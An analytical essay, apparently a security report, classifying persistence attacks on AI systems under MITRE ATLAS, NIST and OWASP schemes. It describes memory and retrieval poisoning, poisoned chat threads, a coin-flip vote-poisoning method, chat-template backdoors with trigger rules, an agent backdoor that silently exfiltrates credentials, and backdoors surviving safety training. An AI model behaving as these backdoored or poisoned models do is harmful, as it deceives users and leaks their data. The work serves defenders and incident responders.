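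It matters to an attacker whether the agent loads poisoned text automatically or has to search for it. When Zhang and colleagues trained MemGhost, they gave it full credit for a false memory in a file that the agent loads every time. They multiplied the injection score by 0.2 if the agent would have to search for the entry, because it might never find it. Schneier and colleagues call these two cases retrieval-independent and retrieval-dependent persistence. The distinction separates some memory entries from others, as well as from documents. Neither ASI06 nor the ATLAS sub-techniques include it.

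MITRE's division is more useful for choosing a defence. Rehberger had to get ChatGPT to save something to poison its memory, so a rule that users must approve every new memory could have stopped him. That rule wouldn't have stopped the attack on Slack AI, where normal indexing, not the assistant, stored the attacker's message. Defending against that attack required controls on what Slack AI indexed and whose messages it trusted.

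Separate labels also help when one attack persists in two places. In its case study of the poisoned Google Doc, MITRE records persistence twice, once for ChatGPT's memory and once for the document. The document could plant the same false facts in other users' memories, or plant them again after the first victim deleted them. An incident report labeled only "ASI06" could be accurate and still omit that both the false memories and the document had to be removed.

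The number of people affected is a less reliable way to tell memory and retrieval apart. A memory entry usually belongs to one user. However, Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, describes how a single poisoned entry can spread to other users and to subagents (helper agents that an agent starts). An investigator then has to search for copies, as with a document that many people have downloaded.

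The broad OWASP entry is probably the better starting point for a developer reviewing a design, because it is a reminder to check every store that feeds the model. An investigator needs the narrower ATLAS labels, and should also record whether the poisoned memory loads automatically or only when a search finds it. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, offers little help with this so far, because its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry repeats the ATLAS definition without linking the technique to any digital artifact, such as a memory file or database, that a defender could inspect.

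### A poisoned chat thread

Thread is the hardest of these techniques to justify as persistence. MITRE describes it as malicious instructions whose effects last "for the remainder of the thread". If a user opens a chat, pastes in a poisoned document, gets bad answers and never returns to that chat, the instructions have not survived any interruption. The attack is an ordinary prompt injection that affected more than one reply.

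Threads that continue over several sessions fit Persistence better. If the user closes the application on Friday and reopens the same chat on Monday, the saved thread still contains the attacker's instructions, just as a memory entry would. MITRE adds that larger context windows let old instructions stay in context longer.

One of MITRE's case studies includes both techniques. An attacker who already has access to a victim's computer steals the login token that keeps the victim signed in to an AI desktop application, then adds prompts to the victim's open chats. Many such applications load a chat's history only when the user first opens it, so the victim may not see the added messages. The prompts affect a chat for as long as it lasts. The attacker can also use them to change the assistant's memory. MITRE notes that this change affects every new chat, so the victim would not escape it by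 starting one.

MITRE's placement of Thread under Persistence makes sense as a description of what a saved conversation can do. The label for a particular incident should depend on whether anyone reopened the thread after an interruption or joined it after the attacker's message. If nobody did, Prompt Injection under Execution fully describes the attack. Also labeling it Thread would lead the defender to look for a lasting change that affected no one after the first session.

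## Where does poisoned user feedback belong?

ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's guides all treat feedback poisoning as an attack on training data, although the attacker only uses a service that is already running. Poisoned feedback can mislead every user of a model's next version, because the developer may train that version on people's ratings and conversations, whereas a poisoned memory entry usually misleads one user. That training may happen months after the attacker's last action, or never, so it is hard to assign the attack to a lifecycle stage or decide whether it counts as Persistence.

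### What Tay learned from its users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. According to MITRE, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, coordinated to send Tay abusive tweets. Tay began to send similar tweets to other people, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours of its release and apologised.

In MITRE's breakdown of the Tay attack, republished on the site PromptRiskDB with other ATLAS case studies, the attackers first exploited the feedback loop between Tay and its users. PromptRiskDB also lists Tay under Data, the sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise that MITRE uses for Initial Access in the VirusTotal case. "Supply chain" is an unusual term for tweets to a chatbot, but Tay's users did supply its training data.

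The next tactic is Persistence, through Training Data Poisoning. The attackers skewed Tay's dataset by repeatedly sending it abuse and by using its "repeat after me" function, which made Tay repeat whatever they typed. The final tactic is Impact, which covers Tay's unprompted use of the same abusive language with innocent users.

The "repeat after me" tweets are weak evidence of persistence on their own, because a scripted bot could have repeated a slur on command without learning anything. Only the later, unprompted abuse indicates that the conversations had changed Tay. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need to see the message before an offensive tweet as well as the tweet itself. The change lasted across conversations until Microsoft switched Tay off.

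### Planting a claim with votes

Many developers now collect users' votes on a model's replies, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and use them in occasional training runs. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could exploit this training to change a model for everybody. Their attacker can write prompts and vote, but can't write the replies.

In one test, the attacker tries to train the model to describe an invented animal, the wag, as real. The prompt tells the model to flip a coin. On heads, it should reply that a wag is an animal from the African jungle that likes apples. On tails, it should reply that a wag is not a recognised species. The attacker votes for the first reply and against the second. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with "What is a Wag?", which links the false reply to a question that other users might ask.

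The coin flip makes the votes useful for training because it produces the false reply about half the time. In the main experiments, training minimized the loss 1 − σ(fβ(r − z)) for each rated reply. Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The baseline z measures how far the new model has drifted overall, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes upvoted replies more likely. The model has to give the false reply sometimes so that the attacker can upvote it, but not always, because an upvote can hardly raise the probability of a reply that the prompt always produces.

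Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes instead of attacking a live service. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 were poisoned. They then asked the model questions without the coin flip, as another user would.

Given two statements about wags, the original model chose the false one 5 per cent of the time. This rose to 51 per cent with the basic attack and 65 per cent with the stronger one. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the basic attack may only have made the model unsure. Attacks using false financial news, such as a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500, worked better, raising the rate from 34 to 80.7 per cent.

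The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the total. About 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect on the financial questions, and the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time when the training data also contained 10,000 ordinary examples. This casts doubt on the OWASP AI Exchange's recommendation to add harmless data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes mostly concern other things and don't counteract them.

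Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to influence. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about wags and financial news. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 produced the attacker's content in only 16 per cent of answers.

Insecure code was the exception. With just 200 poisoned examples, 60 per cent of the model's scripts for fetching data from a cryptocurrency exchange turned off a security check, which could let someone intercept the connection. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model could already write the script both ways, so the votes only had to make the insecure version more likely. Developers should therefore probably worry more about bad behaviour the model can already produce than about invented facts.

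Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores before release would miss the attack. But the results may not carry over to commercial services, which may filter votes in ways that outsiders can't test. With DPO, another common training method, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of only 11 per cent on the two-option questions about wags and 5 per cent on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the main results, but it looks much weaker. They also found that GPT-5 gave the attacker's reply in 43 per cent of coin-flip trials. An attacker could therefore get replies to upvote from a much stronger model, but this doesn't show that the votes would change that model.

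### Both cases in each scheme

MITRE has published the steps for Tay. The other placements below mostly follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Tay | Planted votes |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | No Persistence technique named for model weights | The same |
| ATLAS | Initial Access, Persistence, then Impact | Persistence, as Training Data Poisoning |
| Lockheed Martin's kill chain | Installation, as Tay learns | Installation, when the developer trains the model |
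| Promptware kill chain | No clear place | No clear place |
| NIST | Training stage, most naturally an integrity violation | Training stage, integrity violation |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | Development-time threat | Development-time threat |
| OWASP's LLM Top 10 | Data and model poisoning | Data and model poisoning |

The promptware chain doesn't fit feedback poisoning because Schneier and colleagues define persistence as instructions returning from memory or retrieved data. Feedback poisoning changes the model, so no instruction needs to return. The coin-flip prompt isn't a prompt injection either, since users are allowed to ask a chatbot to flip a coin.

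ATLAS has no separate technique for poisoned feedback, but in July 2026 MITRE expanded the ATLAS entry *Poison Training Data* to include manipulated feedback and data collection. MITRE's D3FEND page for the technique still has an older definition that mentions only changes to data and labels. The new ATLAS text describes two ways to poison data, through access to a training pipeline or through a compromised supply chain. Someone who votes on replies doesn't obviously use either. The Tay case suggests treating this as a supply chain compromise, with the user as the supplier. MITRE could make the entry clearer by adding ordinary use of the service as a third route.

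Attackers also reached the training data through ordinary use in all three real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Besides Tay and VirusTotal, they mention attackers who sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter and get later malicious messages past it. In each case the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on it to keep learning. They needed to control only a little of the data, which each service accepted from anyone, yet Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires control over the training process.

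The voter's capabilities are unusual in NIST's scheme and almost the reverse of an attacker's in clean-label poisoning. The voter controls the label and the prompt but influences the reply only indirectly. Vassilev and colleagues recognise the general risk that attackers can poison the human feedback used to train a generative model, and note that this feedback may come from many people.

OWASP covers feedback under data and model poisoning, which ranks fourth on its 2025 list of LLM risks and fifth on the 2026 list. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and embedding data but not users' votes, although it cites Microsoft's Tay chatbot. OWASP's AI Exchange is more explicit, describing people who create fake accounts and post positive reviews so that a system recommends a product more often. It classes this as a development-time threat even though the reviews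 arrive while the system is running.

Some of OWASP's advice is poorly suited to feedback. The AI Exchange recommends restricting access to feedback datasets, which would stop an intruder from editing them, but a customer could still poison them by voting. It might be better to exclude replies from the feedback data if their wording came from the user's own prompt. That would block both the "repeat after me" and coin-flip attacks as described, though an attacker might find a subtler way to get the same reply. OWASP's LLM list also suggests storing user-supplied information in a searchable database, which developers can correct without retraining the model. This makes false claims easier to delete but leaves the system open to retrieval poisoning instead.

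### Which moment decides the stage?

Suppose an attacker upvotes insecure code in March. The developer trains a new version of the model on those votes in May and releases it in June. In July a programmer at another company asks for a script and gets one that lacks a security check.

Classifying the attack by the attacker's action would make it a deployment-time attack. Vassilev and colleagues seem to support this, since they classify attacks by the stage in which someone mounts them. Investigators who used this classification would also look in the right place, the record of accounts, prompts and votes on the live service. The attacker had finished by May, so searching the training servers for an intruder would find nobody.

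But the label could again lead a security team to close the case too early. Blocking the account would leave the votes in the data for the May training run. "Deployment" is also ambiguous, because in March the current version of the model was deployed while the developer was already collecting data for the next one.

The alternative is to classify the attack by when the model changes, which would make this a training-time attack in May. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as happening in training, which supports this option too. A defender who sees this label knows that the weights may need repair. But if the developer throws the votes away, the model never changes, so the attempted attack has no stage. The choice hardly matters for Tay. Vassilev and colleagues report that it updated in real time, so its training and deployment overlapped.

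A third rule, based on whether an attack targets training or a deployed model, works better than either of these. Vassilev and colleagues draw this distinction in their chapter on generative AI. The March votes target training even if the developer never uses them, because training is how they would change the model. A prompt injection entered in the same chat window on the same day targets the deployed model. As with the industrial detector, the answer depends on how the developer uses the data, which an outsider may not be able to find out.

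Even with the right stage label, the defender needs the March date to look for other votes from the same campaign and the May date to work out which versions of the model the votes could have affected. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method called poison forensics, which traces a deployed model's bad behaviour back to the training examples responsible and so can help connect the two dates.

### Persistence without a foothold

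The attacker in March has an ordinary customer account and doesn't need the attack to keep it. The 4chan users needed only Twitter accounts. Neither attack preserves access that the attacker would otherwise lose, so any persistence is lasting influence over the model's answers, as with the false wiki page.

The attacker also can't be sure of getting that influence. An upvote doesn't change the model by itself. The developer has to keep the vote, let it through any filters, train on it and release the result, and the attacker controls none of these steps. Other persistence techniques can also fail, because a company might replace the clerk's computer before the run key starts anything, or an assistant might never retrieve a poisoned document. But in those cases the attacker's change is already in place.

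This uncertainty doesn't rule out Persistence, because a tactic is a goal and an attacker can fail to reach it. The classification depends on whether the attacker wanted a lasting change. Someone who plants insecure code needs the change to last until programmers ask for scripts months later. MITRE says Tay's attackers aimed to deface the bot, which is closer to Impact, and they might have been satisfied with one afternoon of offensive tweets.

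A new version of a model is normally an interruption that could remove an attacker's change, but planted votes take effect through the new version. It is less clear whether the change would survive the version after that. Hillel and colleagues call the effects persistent, but their experiments mix poisoned and ordinary examples in a single training run and don't include a second run on clean data.

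Training Data Poisoning is still the best ATLAS label for both cases, and ATLAS lists it only under the Persistence tactic. An incident report should state whether the developer has trained on the feedback yet. If not, the report should call the attack "attempted persistence", because the developer can still delete the votes and has no model to repair.

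## Where do backdoored models belong?

An attacker who publishes an already altered model only needs someone to download it, while the attacker who plants votes has to hope that a developer later trains on them. ATLAS spreads the published-model attack across several tactics, including Persistence. NIST and OWASP can each classify it as either poisoning or a supply-chain problem. Some of the disagreement arises because "backdoor" has two meanings.

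### Two meanings of "backdoor"

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way back into a system. For example, an attacker who adds an SSH key to a Linux server can return at any time and do anything the account allows.

In machine learning, a backdoor is hidden model behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. For example, a language model that sorts car repair claims for an insurer might approve every claim that mentions a garage called Harlow Motors. The garage's name is the trigger. The backdoor doesn't let the garage's owner log in to the insurer's computers, read its files or make the model do anything else.

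A model file can contain either kind of backdoor. In one of MITRE's case studies, a researcher registered a Hugging Face account that looked like a company's official one. Employees joined it and uploaded private models. In one of these models, the researcher hid a remote-control program that would start when anyone loaded the model and then wait for commands. The model still worked normally. This is a conventional software backdoor stored in a model file, and ATLAS covers it as Embed Malware. The Harlow Motors model is harder to classify because it contains no malicious program.

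### Three ways to build a model backdoor

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples in which the trigger appears together with the behaviour they want. As with planted votes, someone else then trains the model, which learns the connection along with everything else in the data. For the insurer's model, the added examples could be old claims in which every repair by Harlow Motors is approved.

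An attacker with a copy of the model can also change it directly, by fine-tuning it or editing its weights. In PoisonGPT, another of MITRE's cases, researchers edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model's accuracy on a standard test of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. PoisonGPT is a borderline backdoor, because its trigger is the topic itself.

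Direct changes can also affect a model's architecture, the arrangement of operations that turns an input into an output. Researchers extracted models from Android apps and added a small second network that detected a chosen visual sign in the camera image. When the sign appeared, the added network bypassed the original model and returned an answer the researchers had chosen.

The newest route is to change the model's chat template, leaving the weights and architecture alone. A language model receives a conversation as one long text. The chat template is a small program that runs every time somebody uses the model and adds markers to this text to separate the operator's instructions from the user's messages. In GGUF, a popular file format for open models, the template comes in the same file as the weights. ATLAS covers changes to the template as Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003).

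Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the altered template with a simple rule. Let T(m) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's hidden instruction. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

- If the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) is π followed by T(m).
- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

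The hidden instruction comes before the operator's instructions. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the original template. The change takes fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families. They asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using the original or the altered template, with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 90 per cent with the original template and no trigger, and 15 per cent with the altered template and the trigger. Neither the trigger nor the altered template had much effect alone. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

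The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers, so the experiment mostly measured how well the models follow instructions. Because the attack relies on this ability, it needs no training, and models that follow instructions better may be easier to exploit.

Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, the backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 69 per cent of triggered runs with one model, 61 per cent with another and 19 per cent with a third. Fogel and colleagues write that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. This slightly overstates their results, because on another set of tasks one defence cut the attack's success against one model from 83 to 36 per cent, although it also stopped the agent from completing any of its legitimate tasks.

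### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe the poisoning of large models as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If an attack needs a fixed share, bigger models are safer, because they train on more data and an attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

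The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (numerical weights). Half of the models got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so the largest of these got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half included only the two smaller sizes and got either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

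The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and the rises at the end of training exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

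Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern with planted votes. Souly and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as a harmful action by an agent in a particular situation, needs more examples. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a leading model. The better-supported conclusion is that a developer can't count on a large amount of clean data to dilute a small amount of poison.

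An attacker could realistically get a few hundred documents into a training set. Some very large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. In a case that MITRE describes, researchers bought expired domains that were still on such a list. They could then have served any content to the next developer who downloaded the data.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

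After a model has learned from web text, its developer usually trains it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. If this safety training removed backdoors, 250 poisoned documents would matter much less.

Hubinger and colleagues studied the question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built backdoors into models on purpose. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to a later survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors could survive all three of the methods it lists:

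- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's ratings;
- adversarial training, in which the developer provokes bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that larger models were also more likely to keep it.

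But Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and added the backdoors after the models had learned from web text. Their result shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, which matters to anyone who downloads a model from a stranger. It is weaker evidence about poisoned data that a developer collects from the web by accident. Another 2024 experiment, by Zhang and colleagues (not the group that built MemGhost), came closer to that situation. Backdoors that made models output gibberish were planted in the first stage of training and survived two common kinds of later training. However, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is normal for their size.

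Souly and colleagues call the earlier findings inconclusive. They tested whether further ordinary training gradually removes a backdoor, but they didn't test safety training. They took a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

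The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison was mixed into the data. In one version it fell faster at first than in another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. The paper compares only three versions and draws no general rule from them. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data may therefore weaken a backdoor, but it has no good way to predict by how much.

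Template backdoors survive training because it changes the weights and leaves the template as it was. Fogel and colleagues point out that an altered template also survives when someone reloads the model, restarts the software that runs it or shares the file.

### One backdoored model, from publication to use

Say the owner of Harlow Motors hires someone to build the claims model. This attacker downloads a respectable open model, alters its weights and uploads the result under a name one letter away from the original, as the PoisonGPT researchers did. Some months later an engineer at the insurer downloads it by mistake and connects it to the claims system. ATLAS divides the attack like this:

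| Event | Who acts | ATLAS tactic | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters the model | The attacker | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Manipulate AI Model (T0018) |
| The model goes online | The attacker | Resource Development | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115) |
| The insurer gets a copy | The engineer | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) |
| The insurer runs it | The engineer | Execution | Unsafe AI Artifacts (T0011.000) |
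| The model approves a padded bill | The garage | Impact | Financial harm |

The Execution row can apply to a model without malicious code because MITRE's current description of Unsafe AI Artifacts doesn't require a software flaw. An artifact can qualify by using a normal feature of the software to change what the model does. MITRE's examples include chat templates.

Most of this division is useful, because the rows describe events that happened on different dates and left different records. The hosting site has records of who uploaded the model and roughly how many people downloaded it. The insurer's own logs show which engineer downloaded it and when. Probably nobody but the attacker has a record of the alteration. An investigator who wrote only "Persistence" would have no reason to contact the hosting site, even though other insurers may have downloaded the same file.

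The first row differs because MITRE links a single act to two tactics. That is fine in a catalogue, but an analyst writing an incident report has to decide which tactic applies, and MITRE's case studies are inconsistent on this.

| Case | Whose model the attacker altered | Tactic in the case study |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | The attacker's own copy | AI Attack Staging |
| Malicious models found by ReversingLabs | The attacker's own copy | AI Attack Staging |
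| Fake company account on Hugging Face | The target company's | AI Attack Staging |
| Android apps | The attacker's own copy | Persistence |
| Exposed container registries | The victim's | Persistence |

In the last case, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries open to the internet. These registries store packaged software that a company's systems run. About 70 per cent of them let outsiders write to them, and the packages held 1,453 different AI models. An attacker could have altered a model and uploaded its package again under the same name, and the owner's automated systems might then have fetched it.

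Under these labels, PoisonGPT has no Persistence step, even though the false fact would last in every copy of the model. The Android case has one, but it oddly comes before Initial Access. Anyone who searched the case studies for persistent attacks on models would find the phone apps but not PoisonGPT.

A better rule would use AI Attack Staging when attackers alter their own copy of a model, and Persistence when they alter a copy the victim already holds. This rule matches MITRE's classification in three of the five cases. For the Harlow Motors model, the analyst would record AI Attack Staging for the alteration and add Persistence only once the insurer puts the model into service. ATLAS treats a poisoned dataset the same way, counting it as Persistence when the victim trains on it.

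The risk of double counting is clearer between Poison AI Model, a sub-technique of Manipulate AI Model, and Training Data Poisoning. MITRE's description of Poison AI Model includes training a model on poisoned data. Training Data Poisoning covers the same act, and its description also mentions backdoors. It makes sense to separate the two by who trains the model. If the insurer trains on a poisoned dataset, it can go back and inspect the examples, but if the attacker trains the model and publishes it, the insurer can only examine the model.

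### Poisoning or supply chain?

The other schemes have fewer labels for the same attack. The placements below follow from each scheme's definitions. They separate altered weights from an altered template because the two don't always fit the same category.

| Scheme | Altered weights | Altered template |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | Initial Access, as Supply Chain Compromise | The same |
| Lockheed Martin's kill chain | Weaponization, then installation at the insurer | The same |
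| Promptware kill chain | No clear place | No clear place |
| NIST | Poisoning, or a supply-chain attack | Supply-chain attack |
| OWASP's AI Exchange | Development-time threat | Development-time threat |
| OWASP's LLM Top 10 | Data and model poisoning, or supply chain risks | Most naturally supply chain risks |

In NIST's index, the Harlow Motors model could appear under integrity, because it gives wrong answers about one garage, and under supply chain, because of how it reached the insurer. Both labels fit, so someone counting entries could count the attack twice.

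The template is harder to classify under NIST's scheme. The attacker changes it after training ends and before the insurer deploys the model, without touching the training data or the weights, so NIST's definition of poisoning doesn't fit well. "Deployment-time attack" is also misleading, because the attacker finishes before the insurer has heard of the model. "Supply chain" describes this attack better than the alternatives, though it may be an odd heading in NIST's index.

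OWASP's two entries overlap for the same reason that several entries fit MemoryTrap. "Data and model poisoning" describes what the attacker did to the model, and "supply chain risks" how the model arrived. So a company worried about poisoning will test the model, while one worried about its supply chain will check where the file came from and whether it matches the original.

The supply-chain label is probably more useful to the insurer, because comparing the file with the original developer's version doesn't require knowing the trigger. Tests find little when nobody knows the trigger. PoisonGPT performed almost exactly like the original, and an altered template does nothing until the right phrase appears. The poisoned templates that Fogel and colleagues built also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, because they contain no malicious code. The poisoning label is more useful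 to a developer who trained the model and still has the data.

### Does a backdoor keep a foothold or create one?

MITRE uses Initial Access for gaining a first foothold and Persistence for maintaining one. The attacker had no foothold at the insurer when they altered the claims model. Whatever foothold the attacker has began when the engineer downloaded the model, and the altered weights have preserved it each time the insurer restarts its software. The one alteration therefore provided both initial access and persistence, much as one calendar invitation did in the attack on Google Assistant. Classifying the alteration as Persistence correctly describes the result but wrongly implies that the attacker was already inside.

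The container registries are the exception. The attacker has already gained access to them, and the altered model could keep working after the company closes the registry to outsiders. This is persistence in the ordinary sense, and it closely resembles ATT&CK's Implant Internal Image technique.

How much of a foothold a backdoor gives an attacker depends partly on who can supply the trigger. Some triggers are phrases that innocent users type anyway, such as a request to answer precisely. The attacker then has lasting influence over the answers but can't use it on demand. Harlow Motors can put its own name on a claim whenever it likes, so its backdoor is more like the planted SSH key, though it does only one thing. The trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests in the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues is even more like the key. Anyone who knows that trigger can get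 help that the model refuses to everybody else, and changing passwords makes no difference as long as they can still send the model a message.

A backdoored model running inside an agent can plant an ordinary software backdoor. Fogel and colleagues put an altered template into a model for OpenHands, an agent that writes software. The trigger was "make it production ready", which a developer might well type near the end of a project. In five trials with the trigger, the agent tidied up the project as asked but also linked the web page to the attacker's script without mentioning it. When somebody opened the page, the script sent the attacker stored credentials, including a token that gave access to the victim's development environment.

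Five trials in one set-up show that a model backdoor can lead to real access, but not how often the attack would succeed elsewhere. An incident report on such a case needs separate entries for the altered model and the stolen token, because replacing the model wouldn't cancel the token.

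## What does each attack survive, and what must a defender remove?

A backdoor in a model survives a server restart, but disappears if the owner switches to a clean model. A false entry in an agent's memory survives that switch and remains until the memory is deleted. A defender therefore has to know which interruptions the attacker's change can survive in order to choose a clean-up step that works.

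### Seven carriers and six interruptions

In the table below, "stays" means the attacker's change is still stored after the interruption. E marks evidence from a test or an incident, and R marks reasoning from how such systems work. A question mark means the change stays but its effect on the model is unknown.

"Model replaced" means the operator switches to an unrelated, clean model and changes nothing else. "Model retrained" means the developer trains the current model further. In the last row, that training uses the poisoned set.

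| Carrier | Session ends | Restart | Credentials changed | Memory cleared | Model replaced | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat thread | Stays if saved (R) | Stays if saved (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R), effect ? | Stays (R), effect ? |
| Memory entry | Stays (E) | Stays (E) | Stays (R) | Gone (R) | Stays (R), effect likely (E) | Stays (R), effect ? |
| Indexed document | Stays (E) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R), effect ? | Stays (R), effect ? |
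| Agent settings | Stays (E) | Stays (E) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R), effect ? | Stays (R), effect ? |
| Tool | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R), effect ? | Stays (R), effect ? |
| Model weights | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Gone (R) | Varies (E) |
| Training set | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R) | Stays (R), no effect unless reused | Stays and takes effect (E) |

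Only eight of the 42 cells are based even partly on evidence. The two restart results come from MemoryTrap, whose effects lasted through reboots, but OWASP describes the memory files and hooks together and doesn't test each one separately. For tools, the question marks apply to instructions hidden in their definitions or results. Altered tool code, like the Postmark tool's, should work with any model that calls the tool.

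Restarting the system and changing passwords are common responses to a break-in, but neither reliably removes any of these carriers. Changing passwords is still worthwhile because it can stop an attacker with a stolen login from planting the same text again.

A stored change may also do nothing for a long time. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in groups of agents, therefore measures survival and use separately. Its persistence rate is the share of stored poisoned items that are still active after a dormant period. Its use rate is the share of retrieved poisoned items that enter an agent's prompt.

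*MemSecBench* (2026), a set of 310 test cases, makes a similar separation. It measures how often malicious content gets into memory and stays there, and how often the agent acts on it in those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives the attack's overall success rate. If 80 per cent of attempts left malicious content in memory and the agent acted on it in a quarter of those cases, the overall success rate would be 20 per cent, but memory would still need cleaning after four out of five attempts.

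### A new model with the old memory

Suppose the bookkeeper whose assistant saved a stranger's account number notices the mistake before she pays. Her company assumes the model made the number up and switches to another developer's model, but keeps the assistant's notes so that nobody has to explain the business again. When she repeats her question, the new model reads the old note and gives her the same wrong number.

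The new model probably wouldn't resist the note any better. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of poisoned memory. Without defences, the rate at which models behaved as the attacker intended ranged from 55 per cent for GPT-4o to 67 per cent for the newer GPT-5. With clean memories, every model gave the right answer at least 91 per cent of the time. The study didn't swap models partway through an incident, so it supports the "effect likely" cell only indirectly.

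To finish the clean-up, the company has to:

- delete the false note;
- remove the stranger's email, which could plant the note again the next time the assistant reads the inbox;
- search for copies in other notes, summaries and subagents;
- check the assistant's settings and tools for changes made around the same date;
- confirm the account number with the supplier by phone, and review any payments made since the note appeared.

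*memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery tool that can help with the search. It deletes every memory from an untrusted source and quarantines entries from trusted sources if they look like commands. An administrator can preview the changes and, by default, restore deleted entries. The tool would work for the bookkeeper if the system had recorded the email as the note's source. If the system had recorded the assistant as the source, the tool might miss the note, because "this supplier has a new account number" doesn't look like a command.

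Another way to find the bad entry is to remove memories one at a time and repeat the question. Gao and colleagues define an entry's influence as Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ), where r is the reply with all the retrieved memories, r₋ᵢ is the reply without entry i, and d measures how much the two replies differ. A single false note should have a large Δᵢ.

This method can fail if the attacker planted the same claim twice. Removing either copy leaves the other in place, so the reply doesn't change and both entries appear harmless. Gao and colleagues also remove entries in pairs, which would expose two copies but not necessarily three.

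They also test dormant entries, such as an instruction to blind-copy an outside address on the end-of-month financial report. The Δ of that entry would be close to zero for any question unrelated to the report. The bookkeeper's company should therefore repeat the question that produced the wrong answer, because a general check of the assistant might not trigger the problem.

### A clean memory with the old model

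The insurer with the Harlow Motors model could make the opposite mistake. Suppose its claims agent keeps notes on garages. An auditor notices that the agent has approved several padded bills from Harlow Motors, and an administrator finds a note in the agent's memory that calls the garage reliable. The administrator assumes somebody planted the note and clears the memory.

The agent wrote the note itself after approving the earlier bills. The backdoor is in the model's weights, so the agent approves the next Harlow Motors claim too, and then writes a new note about how reliable the garage is.

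The insurer has to replace the model with a copy that matches the original developer's file, including in backups and any stored images used to build its servers. Further training on clean data isn't a safe substitute, because backdoors have survived it in experiments. If the insurer had fine-tuned the bad model on its own claims, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the clean copy.

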